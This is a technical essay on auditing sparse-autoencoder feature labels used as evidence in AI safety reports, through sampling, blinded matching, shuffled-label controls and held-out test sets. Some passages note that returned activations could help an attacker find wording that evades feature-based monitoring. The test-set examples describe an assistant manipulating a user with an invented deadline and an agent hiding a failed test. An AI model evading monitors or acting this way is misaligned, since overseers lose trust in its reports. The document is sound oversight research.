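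The study has several limits as evidence about a safety report. It used one scorer, one layer per model and passages of only 32 tokens, while the transcripts in system cards can involve many steps. It doesn't claim that its results hold for other scorers, layers or SAEs. It sampled only from the 100 passages that activated each feature most strongly, so it measures instability only among strong activations. The same model also paraphrased the labels and scored them, which may have made the scores look less sensitive to wording than they are.

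### How many examples and samples to require

A reasonable minimum is 60 examples per band, because finding no failures among 60 rules out a failure rate much above 5%. The reviewer should ask for at least twice as many from any band that holds most of the activating examples. One sample is enough, since the confidence interval accounts for chance. With five bands, the reviewer needs at least 300 examples per feature, or 15,000 for 50 features. At 20 seconds each, a person would take about 83 hours to judge them, so the reviewer would need to use a language model as the judge or check fewer features.

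For automated scores, a reviewer should require at least five independent samples, with a separate result for each. The developer should use the published label every time and change only the passages. If s is the standard deviation between samples, the average of five has a 95% margin of about 1.2s. With two samples the margin is about 9s, which is too wide to be useful, and with ten it is about 0.7s. For a detection score where s is 0.05, five samples give a margin of about 0.06. That is enough to distinguish a score of 0.6 from one of 0.8, but closer scores would need ten samples or more passages in each sample. Using 40 passages per sample instead of 10 roughly halves s.

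### What the answers disclose

Counts disclose the least. A number between 0 and 40 carries at most 5.4 bits, so five of them carry at most about 27 bits, less than four characters of ordinary text. The shares disclose somewhat more because they show how a feature's activations are distributed over a private corpus, and total numbers would also show how often the feature is active there. Repeated requests are riskier because a reviewer who could ask for the same count with and without one document would learn about that document. The developer can prevent this by setting a minimum corpus size and limiting the number of requests.

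Redacted excerpts let the reviewer see why an example does or does not fit the label, but the remaining text may still reveal confidential information. Removing a customer's name from a coding transcript does not hide what the customer was building or how a grader scored the work. The developer also decides what to remove, and could withhold examples that embarrass it. To limit this, the reviewer can ask for excerpts from randomly selected examples in every activation band, including some that the judge marked as not fitting, and for a count of the examples the developer refused to show.

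A paraphrase hides the original wording but discloses its meaning, so it protects an author's phrasing much better than it protects a trade secret or the steps of a cyberattack. Like a redaction, it can also remove whatever activated the feature. If the developer rewrites "she secretly copied the client list" as "she copied the client list without telling anyone", the toy feature stops activating. The reviewer can use such changes as evidence if the developer reports the activation before and after each rewrite. A large drop across many paraphrases would suggest that the feature responds to particular words, which the reviewer could not have learned from the counts.

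## Can labels be tested by blinded matching?

In blinded matching, a judge sees evidence about one feature and several labels, and has to pick the developer's label for that feature without being told which it is. This leaves less room for leniency than asking a judge whether passages fit a label, since a lenient judge could accept almost anything as "deception". The success rate from guessing is known, so a reviewer can calculate whether the judge did better than chance. The evidence can be the developer's hidden examples or the feature's activations on the reviewer's own texts.

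### Matching on hidden examples

If the evidence is the developer's text, the judge has to work inside the developer's systems:

1. The reviewer names the features to test and supplies three wrong labels for each.
2. The developer draws activating examples at random from the whole activation range, using the reviewer's random seed.
3. In each trial, the judge reads one example with the active tokens marked and picks one of four labels, which appear in random order.
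4. The developer returns the number of times the judge picked each label.

Lindsey, Cunningham and Conerly (2024), writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, used a similar choice task to compare SAEs. They gave Claude the strongest examples of two features and another passage, and asked which feature the passage was more likely to activate. They used no labels, but replacing each feature's examples with its label would make this a test of labels. They present the method as preliminary. In an accompanying case study, the scores improved as SAEs improved by other measures, but they were probably too coarse to distinguish similar SAE designs.

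The judge should see only one example per trial, because showing more can raise the score even when the label is no better. The toy "deception" feature, which actually responds to the word "secretly", has 1,000 activating examples, of which 238 are about deception. Suppose the three wrong labels are unrelated to all of these examples, and the judge picks "deception" if it sees at least one passage about deception and otherwise picks one of the four labels at random. It would be right about 43% of the time with one example per trial and about 95% of the time with ten.

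### How many correct picks rule out guessing

With m labels to choose from, a guess is right with probability 1/m. The probability of at least c correct guesses in n trials is

P(X ≥ c) = Σ C(n, k) (1/m)ᵏ (1 − 1/m)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from c to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. The table gives the smallest passing result for several tests.

| Test | Correct picks needed | Probability by guessing |
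|---|---|---|
| 40 features, one trial each, four labels | 16 of 40 | 2.6% |
| One feature, four labels | 9 of 20 | 4.1% |
| One feature, two labels | 15 of 20 | 2.1% |
| One of 50 features tested separately, four labels | 12 of 20 | 0.09% |

In the first test, guessing would give 10 correct picks on average. Fifteen would not be enough at the 5% level, because guessing produces 15 or more with probability 5.4%. A result of 16 shows that the labels as a set carry some information, but it is weak evidence about any one of them. If the judge always recognised 8 of the labels and guessed on the other 32, it would also average 16 correct picks. The reviewer could not tell which 8 were good, and the label that a safety report relies on might be among the 32.

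Judging a single label takes repeated trials, each with a new passage, because a model that sees the same passage again will usually give the same answer. Nine correct picks out of 20 are enough for one label to pass at the 5% significance level. But if the reviewer tests 50 labels this way, about two useless ones will pass by luck. Dividing the 5% level by 50 prevents this and raises the requirement to 12 correct picks.

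A label can pass and still be poor. If the judge is right on every passage that fits the label and guesses on the rest, a success rate of *a* corresponds to a precision of (4*a* − 1)/3. Nine correct picks out of 20 then means a precision of only about 27%, whereas a label that fits 90% of the examples should produce 18 or 19 correct picks. The reviewer should therefore ask for the success rate as well as whether the label passed.

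These thresholds assume that the reviewer fixes the number of trials in advance. A reviewer who checks the results after every trial and stops when they look good will pass too many labels. Khera, in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, proposes a method that allows early stopping and limits the expected share of false positives among the features that pass. Khera applies it to experiments that remove a feature, but it also works for matching. The reviewer starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 2.4 after each correct pick and by 0.53 after each wrong one. For a judge that guesses among four labels, the average multiplier is 1, and the probability that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Four correct picks in a row are enough to reach 20. However, a reviewer who continues to 20 trials needs 11 correct picks, compared with 9 when the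 number of trials is fixed in advance.

### How easy wrong labels inflate the result

The calculations also assume that a judge with no real knowledge of the feature would pick each label equally often. This assumption fails when the wrong labels are easy to rule out. If the choices for the toy feature are "deception", "Arabic script", "American football" and "Python imports", the judge will pick "deception" for "she secretly copied the client list" without any evidence that deception is what activates the feature, and would pick "secrecy" just as easily if it were listed instead.

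If the judge can use the passage's general subject to rule out two of the wrong labels for each of 40 features, and must guess between the remaining two, it will get 20 right on average and reach the threshold of 16 about 92% of the time. In that case, reaching the threshold would show only that the labels have roughly the right subject, and a safety report usually needs more than that.

The wrong labels should therefore describe near negatives, texts that resemble what the true label describes but do not fit it. For "deception", they might be "secrecy", "fiction about liars" and "honest mistakes". For Anthropic's "fake or suspicious content" feature, "fraud" would be a good choice because it is the main competing interpretation. A wrong label can also name the same word in a different context. Paulo and colleagues note that a label can score well on fuzzing by identifying the right tokens,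 even if it misses the contexts in which they activate the feature, especially if the tokens are common.

A developer can find near negatives without reading any text, by looking for features whose directions point nearly the same way. EleutherAI tried this in 2024 because it considered random counterexamples a weak test of precision. It measured how close two features are by the cosine of the angle between their directions:

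cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) = dᵢ · dⱼ / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖dⱼ‖)

The method did not fully account for features that are active together, so EleutherAI left the results in an appendix. The same problem affects matching. If a passage activates both the "deception" and "secrecy" features, both labels may be correct, and the judge can lose a point for a reasonable answer. The developer can exclude such passages, as long as it reports how many it excluded.

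Near negatives can also be passages. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, use similarity to find close negative sentences and report that these are better at showing that a label is false. They say that automatically written labels tend to be too broad and to ignore features with several meanings, and that their test exposes biases in existing methods. They also propose labels made up of separate components, which would let a reviewer use matching to test each part of a label such as "buffers, film buffs and Buffy" separately. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, study features selected for reasoning, for which text that merely copies the style of reasoning is a natural near negative.

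The judge may also prefer some labels for reasons unrelated to the passage. A label that a person rewrote could stand out among labels from an automated pipeline, and some models favour the first option. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) shows how to deal with such preferences in a test of the descriptions that activation verbalizers write. The test uses 658 pairs of similarly worded passages and, for each pair, a question whose answer differs between the two passages. The judge gets both answers as options, in both orders. Without a description, it scores at chance on every pair.

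A reviewer can form groups of four features with similar labels and offer the same four labels for every feature in the group. A judge that ignores the passages and always picks its favourite label will then be right for exactly one of the four features, a success rate of 25%.

### Matching on the reviewer's own texts

In the second design, the reviewer writes all the texts, for instance five for each of four labels, and sends all 20 to the developer. The developer runs the model and its SAE on them and returns one feature's activation on every token, identifying the feature only by a code letter. The reviewer picks the label that best fits the activations and records the choice before the developer reveals which feature it was. Each further trial for the same feature needs new texts, so 20 trials take 400 texts. The thresholds are the same as before.

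A reviewer who sends texts with and without the word "secretly" would quickly find out what the toy feature responds to. The feature would be active on "I secretly like this song" and inactive on every deception text that lacks the word. If "the word 'secretly'" is one of the four labels, the reviewer will pick it, and "deception" will fail the test.

For such comparisons, the reviewer can use pairs of texts like those of Lindsey and colleagues. They asked a language model for two sentences, one involving a concept and one that avoids it but is otherwise as similar as possible. Their concepts included "a person deceiving another person" and "a person keeping a secret". A feature was often active on one text but not on another, even though their interpretation of it applied equally well to both. For example, a "flower" feature might be active on a description of one kind of flower but not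 another.

Matching on hidden examples can't reveal this problem, because every passage already activates the feature. Matching on the reviewer's texts can reveal it, which gives some evidence about sensitivity. It gives less evidence about precision, since those texts may not include whatever most often activates the feature in the developer's corpus.

A feature may be inactive on every text, and the reviewer should decide beforehand how to count that result. The toy feature was active on 6% of passages about deception, so it would be inactive on all five deception texts in about 73% of trials. It is reasonable to count a feature that is inactive on every text as a miss if some of the texts plainly fit the developer's label.

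Silence can also result from a technical mistake. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) recomputed activations for short stored passages, and they hardly matched the published ones (median correlation 0.082). The cause was a missing marker that normally opens each text, and restoring it raised the correlation to 0.978. Before the trials start, the developer should therefore show that it can reproduce the known activations for a few public texts.

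### A rule that ignores the label and beats the scorers

Blinded matching has an advantage over detection and fuzzing because the scorer compares all four labels in a trial with the same passage, so the developer's cropping or marking can't reveal the true label. In detection and fuzzing, the scorer has to tell activating passages from silent ones, and Chen found that the way common pipelines build these passages can reveal the answer.

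Chen studied fuzzing results on Neuronpedia, a public website that stores SAE features with their labels and scores. The sample had 500 random features of GPT-2 small and 1,001 scoring runs, nearly all by Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B. A typical run has 20 activating passages and 5 silent ones, each with some tokens marked. Chen compared the scorers with a rule that accepts a passage whenever its centre token is marked, regardless of the label or the text.

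The measure is balanced accuracy, which gives activating and silent passages equal weight:

balanced accuracy = ½ (share of activating passages accepted + share of silent passages rejected)

The rule reached 0.979, while the model scorers averaged 0.838. It works because the pipeline cuts most activating passages around the strongest activation, which falls on the centre token, the ninth of 17, in 91.3% of them. The centre token is therefore marked in those passages. In silent passages, the pipeline marks fixed positions that almost never include the centre.

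Neuronpedia does not store which tokens had marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version of the code had produced the runs. A wrong guess would affect only the positions of the marks in silent passages. If those positions were random, the centre rule would score 0.880, which is still above the scorers' average, but it would beat them on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which is not a clear difference. A rule that uses only the number of marks avoids this uncertainty, and it scored 0.969. Silent passages had 3.6 marks on average, compared with 1.9 for activating ones.

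Other pipelines have different cues. In the current version of delphi, EleutherAI's scoring library, every silent passage has a mark at one fixed position, but only 4.3% of activating passages do. In newer Neuronpedia runs on a larger model, Gemma 2 2B, the strongest activation can be anywhere in the passage, and the centre rule's score falls to 0.552. A rule based on the number of marks still scores 0.981, against 0.794 for the scorers, although this result covers only 27 runs. SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs, shows its passages without marks, so no rule based on marks can work there.

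Even without any marks, the order of the passages in OpenAI's simulation data for GPT-2 XL reveals which ones activate a neuron most strongly, because the files list the top five first. A rule that predicts activity on those five and none elsewhere had a correlation of 0.227 with the true activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. Chen chose this rule after seeing the data, and GPT-4 did not see the order of the passages. The comparison shows only that a rule can score this well without using the labels.

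### The most that marks alone can achieve

Chen also gives an upper limit for any rule that uses only the marks. Let P₊ be the distribution of marks on activating passages and P₋ the distribution on silent ones. Then

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ (1 + TV(P₊, P₋))

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of marks. It is 1 if the marks always reveal the answer and 0 if the distributions are identical.

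In the delphi figures, for example, the fixed position has a mark in 100% of silent passages and 4.3% of activating ones, a difference of 0.957. A rule that rejects every passage with a mark there can therefore score ½ (1 + 0.957), or about 0.978, the value Chen measured.

The formula also suggests a remedy, which is to give each silent passage the marks of a randomly chosen activating passage. The marks then have the same distribution in both kinds of passage, so any rule that uses only the marks scores 0.5 on average, and a scorer can do better only by using the text. Chen derived this mathematically but did not build such a test.

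### Whether the scorers used the cues

A cue distorts a score only if the scorer uses it. To check whether three scorers used the centre rule, Chen looked at the few passages on which it gives the wrong answer, 16 for each scorer. Eleven were activating passages without a mark at the centre, and the scorers accepted 9, 9 and 10 of them. The other five were silent passages with a mark at the centre, and all three scorers rejected every one. The scorers evidently did not follow the centre rule on these passages, though the sample is small.

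It is less clear whether they used the number of marks, because they tended to be more accurate on features where that rule also did well. A 2024 observation by EleutherAI suggests that they may not have. EleutherAI's wrongly marked passages also had a fixed number of marks, yet its scorers failed badly on them, which would be surprising if those scorers had been counting marks.

Chen cut 64-token passages from web text at random offsets, so that the strongest activation would not fall at a predictable position, and tested whether labels still helped a model predict activations. For 49 features, the predictions of a commercial model called Jev had a correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it was given the real labels, and 0.013 when labels were swapped between features. The best rule based on a fixed position reached 0.015. An open Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored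 0.194 with the real labels and 0.019 with swapped ones. Labels therefore contain information about features that a scorer can use without the position cue.

Jev's average on Neuronpedia's passages was 0.478, so its scores were higher where the cue was present. The two sets also differ in length and in their share of silent passages, and either difference could have contributed. Features ranked fairly similarly in the two sets (rank correlation 0.732), and Chen's preregistered test did not show that the cue had reordered them. This is weak evidence that the cue does not distort rankings, because the test used one scorer and one SAE, and on artificial data it reliably detected a distortion only when the cue made up at least 70% of the mix that determined the ranking.

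### Controls for tests the reviewer can't see

Someone who opens a few activating passages on Neuronpedia may notice that the strongest activation is nearly always on the middle token. An outside reviewer who receives only a score of 0.84 cannot notice this. The reviewer should therefore also require the score with shuffled labels and the score of the best rule that ignores the label, both for the same passages. Chen counts a score as evidence about a label only if it is higher than the score of every rule that ignores the label and falls to the level of those rules or below when the labels are shuffled.

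For the shuffled-label control, the developer swaps labels between features and reruns the test, changing nothing else. If the score stays high, the scorer is using something other than the label. A random swap exposes cues in the passages well but is an easy test of the label itself. A scorer will reject "Arabic script" for the toy feature and accept "deception", even though neither is right. The developer should therefore also swap labels between similar features. If "secrecy" scores about as well as "deception", the test gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

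Shuffling labels alone can fail to show that most of a score is available without them. Chen trained a scorer on Neuronpedia's passages and tested it on features it had not seen before. It scored 0.526 with the real labels, and the same model trained without any labels scored 0.438. Shuffling the labels cut the first score by more than two thirds, which on its own would suggest that the scorer depends mainly on labels. On the passages with random offsets, the scorer with real labels scored only 0.193.

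The reviewer can write the label-free rules without seeing any passages. These rules should at least cover the position of marks, the number of marks and the order of the passages. The developer runs the rules and returns a score for each. For blinded matching, the equivalent rules pick the first label, the longest label or the most general one. If a label's score is below the best rule's score, its size is not evidence that the label is good, though this does not prove that the label is bad.

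Rules can only cover cues that someone has thought of, so the reviewer should also ask for the code that selects, crops and marks the passages. This code contains no private text. A list of settings is not a substitute. For example, delphi's "center examples" setting has done the opposite of what its name says since a change to the code. Chen also found that the library showed the explainer 10 of the 50 activating passages that it later used to test the label.

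### What the two designs disclose

Matching on hidden examples discloses very little if the developer returns only totals. The number of times the judge picked each of four labels in 20 trials carries at most 11 bits. These totals are more useful than a single success rate because they show which wrong label the judge preferred. If the judge picked "secrecy" 11 times and "deception" 5 times, the reviewer learns something about the feature without reading an example.

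The labels can be a bigger disclosure risk than the totals. A reviewer who can write any wrong label could offer "messages about a planned merger" and learn from the judge's picks whether the hidden text mentions one. The developer can prevent this by approving the labels in advance or by allowing only labels of other features. It should report how many labels it rejects, because it might otherwise remove the near negatives that make the test difficult.

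Matching on the reviewer's texts discloses none of the developer's text, but it gives the reviewer many more numbers. With 400 texts of 32 tokens each, the developer returns 12,800 activations per feature. Someone with that many activations could work out which rewordings keep a feature from activating, which would help an attacker avoid detection if the developer uses that feature to monitor its model. Returning only an activation band for each text would reduce the risk, but the reviewer would no longer see which word activated the feature.

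This design also shows the developer the reviewer's texts. A developer that keeps the texts could adjust its labels until they pass, so the reviewer needs new texts for every round.

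## What happens when the label is generated again from the reviewer's own text?

Blinded matching can only compare labels that someone has already thought of. If the list for the toy "deception" feature doesn't include "the word 'secretly'", the judge can't pick it. To find labels missing from the list, a reviewer can have an explainer write a new label from the reviewer's own text, then test which label better predicts the feature's activations.

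### How the reviewer obtains a new label

1. The developer states the exact wording of its label, which it can't change later.
2. The reviewer divides a corpus at random into a writing set and a test set, and sends both to the developer.
3. The developer runs the model and its SAE on the corpus and returns the position and strength of every non-zero activation.
4. The reviewer's explainer writes a label from the writing set, using activating passages from every activation band and some passages on which the feature is silent.
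5. A scorer uses each label to predict which passages in the test set activate the feature.

The developer's examples play no part in this. The developer returns only numbers, and they describe text that the reviewer already has.

The reviewer should split the corpus by document, because dividing an article between the writing set and the test set would make the two sets too similar. The test set also has to be new to the developer's explainer, which may have seen any public web page. Private text, or text published after the label was generated, avoids this problem.

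### Comparing the labels by their predictions

Similar wording is weak evidence that two labels agree. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to write labels and used a judge to compare them with existing ones. The judge counted two labels as agreeing if they overlapped strongly, one was a subset of the other, or they were directly associated. Under that rule, "the word 'secretly'" could count as agreeing with "deception".

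Labels with different wording can lead to the same predictions. One feature that Meng and colleagues examined activates on "gu" at the start of unrelated words such as "guarana", "Gucci" and "Guillaume". Its public label was "Gu followed by letters or syllables", and their model wrote "gu- prefix". A scorer would accept nearly the same passages under either label. The predictions could differ on words like "argue", but only if the scorer took the longer label to include "gu" in the middle of a word.

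Labels that sound alike can make very different predictions. Suppose the reviewer tests "acting secretly" and "the word 'secretly'" on the toy feature, with these invented results:

| Test passages | Feature | Correct with "acting secretly" | Correct with "the word 'secretly'" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 containing "secretly" | Active | 90 | 100 |
| 50 about secret acts, in other words | Silent | 0 | 50 |
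| 50 on other subjects | Silent | 50 | 50 |
| All 200 | | 140 (70%) | 200 (100%) |

Without the middle group, the scores would be 93% and 100%, and the labels would look almost equally good. Only passages where the labels disagree can show which is better, so the reviewer should find or write some. If both labels were equally good, each would be right on about half of the disagreements, and a split of 15 to 5 or wider in 20 disagreements would happen only about 4% of the time.

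A label can score lower than another without being worse. Parkhamchuk and Payne compared labels from EleutherAI's delphi library with labels that human experts wrote after testing prompts and steering the model. For one feature, delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", had a detection score of 97.5%. The experts' label, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. Both labels cover "so far", and the other phrases are rare in random text, so the difference in content can hardly explain the gap. The scorer probably had trouble applying the longer label. Across 27 features, the experts' labels averaged 58% on detection and delphi's 85%, although Parkhamchuk and Payne considered the experts' labels better by their own criteria. A reviewer whose careful new label scores lower than a short one should therefore read some of the passages that the scorer classified differently under the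 two labels.

Both labels may also score poorly because no short description fits the feature. Meng and colleagues read the strongest examples for 200 random features of one large SAE and found no coherent pattern for 155 of them. The public label was accurate for 23 of the other 45. If a feature has no pattern, two explainers would probably describe it differently, and neither label would belong in a safety report.

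### Labels that change with the corpus

The best-known warning about labels based on a single corpus predates the use of SAEs on language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for meaning in individual neurons of BERT, an early language model. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described characters taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Someone who saw only one corpus would have had grounds for a confident label, but that label would not have fit the sentences from the other two.

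Bolukbasi and colleagues then had two people look for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set held the most strongly activating sentences or random ones. Both people found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of the sets for randomly chosen directions, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. Across four corpora, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

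This is partly because each corpus covers only a narrow range of sentences. BERT also represents similar sentences in similar ways, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to have something in common. Some meanings held more widely. Within a single corpus, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 23–30% of word–neuron pairs, but only 1.9% of pairs did this in all four corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing every interpretation on several datasets.

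These results do not carry over directly to SAE features, since researchers train SAEs because neurons mix meanings. But the corpus still matters. Paulo and colleagues found that, on the same 10 million tokens, about 10% of the features in a 16,000-feature SAE were active fewer than 200 times, compared with 30% in a 131,000-feature SAE. They suggest that the larger SAE learned more features specific to particular datasets. A very large SAE may therefore have many features that a reviewer's general web text rarely activates.

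### A wrong label or a feature with several meanings

If the developer's label fails on the reviewer's text, it may be wrong, or the feature may respond to different things in different domains. To find out, the reviewer can ask for both labels to be scored on both corpora. A judge inside the developer's systems scores them on the hidden text and returns only the totals. The accuracies below are invented:

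| Explanation | Developer's label, developer's text | Developer's label, reviewer's text | New label, developer's text | New label, reviewer's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's label is wrong | 60% | 58% | 90% | 92% |
| The feature's meaning depends on the domain | 90% | 58% | 57% | 92% |
| No short label fits | 58% | 56% | 55% | 59% |

In the second case, the developer can keep its label for text like its own, but should state that restriction. If the developer refuses to score the new label, the reviewer can write separate labels from news, code and fiction, and score each on the other two. This can show that a feature has several meanings, but not which one applies to the developer's text.

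The reviewer can also check whether a feature has several meanings without using a label. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) gave a judge four passages that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. People averaged 65% on 56 features of a small model, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same features correlated closely with theirs (0.85). A reviewer already has the passages and activations this test needs. If the judge does well when the activating passages all come from one domain but poorly when they come from several, the feature probably has more than one meaning. The odd passage has to come from one of the same domains, or its subject will give it away.

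*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* gives a theoretical reason to expect such features. According to this 2026 paper, an SAE with a limited number of features can rebuild the model's internal activity more accurately if concepts that often occur together share a feature. Deception and secrecy, for example, often occur together in stories. To tell whether a feature responds to one or both, the reviewer needs a corpus that includes passages about secrets that deceive nobody and passages about open lies.

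### How much text a rare feature needs

A small corpus may not activate a rare feature at all. If a feature is active on a fraction *r* of tokens and its activations are independent, the probability that it stays silent on a corpus of N tokens is approximately

P(silent) = e^(−rN)

Activations tend to cluster, so they are not independent. Paulo and Belrose found that many features are active on several tokens in the same passage. The last column of this table assumes that activations come in groups of four. The feature is active on one token in a million.

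| Corpus size | Expected active tokens | Chance of silence, if independent | Chance of silence, in groups of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 1 | 37% | 78% |
| 3 million tokens | 3 | 5% | 47% |
| 10 million tokens | 10 | Under 0.01% | 8% |

A feature's failure to activate on a general corpus therefore does not refute its label. Writing a new label takes even more text. To have a 95% chance of finding at least 20 separate examples, the reviewer would need about 28 million tokens if the activations were independent, and about 112 million if they came in groups of four.

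Passage length also affects how many features activate. In the larger SAE that Paulo and colleagues studied, 15% of features never activated on 256-token passages, compared with 5% on 1,024-token passages, the length used to train the SAE. If a reviewer cuts documents into short pieces, features that need more context may not activate.

Features that never activate on a large public corpus may still activate on other inputs. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tested features of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, that had no known activating examples. They tried up to 1,600 specially written prompts on each feature. The prompts activated 62% of the features from the model's residual stream, which carries information between layers, but only 9.1% of those from its MLP layers, a type of processing step within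 each layer. In 73% of the successful cases, the prompt was just a start-of-text marker and a single token. Such a prompt shows that the feature can activate, but gives little reason to believe any particular label.

A reviewer can reduce the amount of text needed by adding passages that fit the developer's label. But if the label is "deception" and most of the added passages are about deception, the new explainer will receive mostly passages on that topic and may repeat the developer's mistake. The writing set should include near negatives and ordinary text, and the reviewer should report results for the added passages separately. If the feature stays inactive on many passages that clearly fit the label, that counts against the label's sensitivity.

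### Labels written without activating examples

An explainer can also write a label from the output tokens that a feature makes more or less likely. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested two ways of finding these tokens. The cheaper one, VocabProj, multiplies the feature's direction d, after normalisation, by the matrix U that the model uses to turn internal activity into scores for output tokens:

w = U · norm(d)

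The explainer then describes what the tokens with the 50 highest and 50 lowest scores in w have in common. The other method, TokenChange, fixes the feature at a high activation while the model processes 32 random prompts, and records which output tokens change most. An outside reviewer can't run either method on a closed model, but the developer can return the token lists, as Anthropic already does in shortened form in its feature displays.

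Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether a label described what activates a feature by having a language model write five sentences that fit the label and five that did not. The label passed if the fitting sentences activated the feature more on average, which is a lenient standard. Labels from activating examples usually did better on this test than output-based labels, but on residual-stream features of Gemma 2 2B, labels that combined the two output methods passed only 3.5 percentage points less often. Output-based labels were generally better at predicting what the model writes when a feature is amplified.

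An output-based label and the developer's label can differ and both be correct. One feature was active on text about business competition and made the model more likely to write about war. Together, these suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared by hand 100 pairs of labels that had passed both of their tests. They judged 41% of the pairs similar and 13% unrelated. In the rest, one label was more general than the other or the two described complementary aspects of the feature.

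Output-based labels can't easily describe features that no output token expresses, such as one that tracks a token's position. VocabProj also works less well in early layers, and the labels depend on how the researchers word the explainer's prompt.

SAEVerbalizer, released in August 2026, writes a label from the feature's direction alone. It adds the direction to a language model's internal activity h on the last four tokens of a fixed prompt:

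h′ = h + α · n · d/‖d‖

The average length of the activity vectors on those tokens is n, and α sets the strength, normally 0.2. The model then completes the sentence "The target concept is:". Meng and colleagues trained its later layers on up to 48,000 features with existing labels, then tested it on features left out of training. In the best setup, a judge found that 52–81% of the new labels agreed with the existing ones, depending on the test set. Agreement was lowest, at 4–11%, for a late layer of the smallest model. Without retraining, the best setup also labeled features from another SAE on the same layer, with 57–66% agreement.

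These figures probably overstate how well the method would work on a typical feature. The test sets included only features whose strongest examples formed a clear pattern that matched the existing label, and the judge was lenient. Meng and colleagues also acknowledge that agreement does not show that a label is correct. SAEVerbalizer was trained on labels based on strong activations, so it may have learned their mistakes. If the explainer often writes "deception" for features like the toy one, SAEVerbalizer may do the same.

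A developer could run SAEVerbalizer for a reviewer and return only a few words per feature. The developer could make the result more independent by training the model on labels that the reviewer's explainer wrote from the reviewer's corpus. The new labels would still need a prediction test.

### What the returned activations disclose

The returned activations still reveal how the developer's model processes the reviewer's text. With enough of them, an attacker could train a detector that imitates the feature, then use it to find wording that avoids monitoring, without sending the developer more queries. Activations for many features would also show which distinctions the model makes, and a competitor might use them as training data. A strong activation on an obscure name could suggest that the model had learned about that person or project, although the feature might just respond to similar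 names. These risks are inferences from how features work, and their size would depend on the model and the number of queries.

Reporting only activation bands hides the exact strengths but not the positions of the active tokens. Suppose a feature is active on 10,000 tokens in a corpus of 10 million. At 32 bits each, the strengths take 320,000 bits. Four bands would reduce this to at most 20,000 bits, but the positions would still take about 114,000 bits. An attacker who wants to avoid detection mainly needs to know where the feature is active.

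Grouping activation strengths into bands has little effect on the label test. Paulo and colleagues argue that a label should mainly separate active from silent passages, because most of the variation in a feature's activations comes from that difference. If strengths were spread evenly over the range, four equal bands would correlate at 0.97 with the exact values. Rounding weak activations to zero does more harm. In the earlier worked example, it would make 70% of the activating examples appear silent, because that share fell in the weakest band. The developer should therefore keep a separate band for weak activations.

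If the developer returned only one band per passage, the reviewer could often find the active word by deleting one word at a time and asking for the activation again. A 32-word passage would need 32 more queries. Query limits would make this difficult, as they should if the aim is to keep the positions private.

Limiting the size of the corpus hurts rare features most, so it would often be better to limit the number of features instead. If a safety report relies on 50 features, the reviewer could pick 10 at random, add any others that support the report's main claims, and use a much larger corpus for those.

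## Does the label hold on the texts that the safety claim is about?

A safety report that cites a "strategic manipulation" feature makes a claim about an AI agent at work, but a general web corpus may contain no examples of an agent manipulating anyone. The reviewer therefore has to write or collect such texts. They form a held-out test set, meaning that the right answers are known and neither the developer nor its explainer has seen the texts. The developer runs the texts through the model and its SAE and returns the feature's highest activation on each one.

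### What goes into the test set

The reviewer first needs a definition, because "strategic manipulation" could mean manipulation that the model reads about or carries out. Anthropic's pipeline for Mythos Preview discarded clusters in which the model was only reading about a concept or writing fiction about it, so such texts count as negatives for a claim about what the model itself does. A workable definition is "the author or agent is trying to change what someone believes or does, by means that the person has not agreed to and would object to".

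| Kind of text | Fits? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear case | Yes | An assistant invents a deadline so that a user approves its request |
| Paraphrase | Yes | The same event, without "deadline" or "urgent" |
| Other language | Yes | The same event in Korean |
| Agent transcript | Yes | A log in which an agent hides a failed test to get its code accepted |
| Fiction | No | A courtier in a novel flatters a king |
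| News | No | A report on a fraud trial |
| Quotation | No | A user pastes in a scam email and asks whether it is genuine |
| Permitted persuasion | No | A user asks for a persuasive letter and receives one |

The reviewer should report each row separately. A feature that is active on 95% of the English stories and 10% of the agent transcripts has a respectable average but is useless for a claim about agents. If a row has 100 texts and the feature is active on 80 of them, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points.

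Translations matter because explainers may leave the language out of a label. Puri and colleagues warn that a language model might name the language when a feature responds to a concept in another language, but omit it when the language is English. A feature labelled "strategic manipulation" may therefore respond only to strategic manipulation in English. The kind of deception can matter too. In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), deception detectors built on SAE features mostly did no better than detectors built on the model's full internal activity, but some did better in a setting where honest answers could cause harm.

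### Matched pairs

The two texts in a matched pair, like Anthropic's contrastive pairs, differ in little except the labelled property. For example, one text might begin "The recipient asked me to argue as hard as I can" and the other "The recipient asked me for a neutral summary", followed by the same one-sided letter. The letter is manipulative only in the second text, because there the recipient had not agreed to a one-sided argument.

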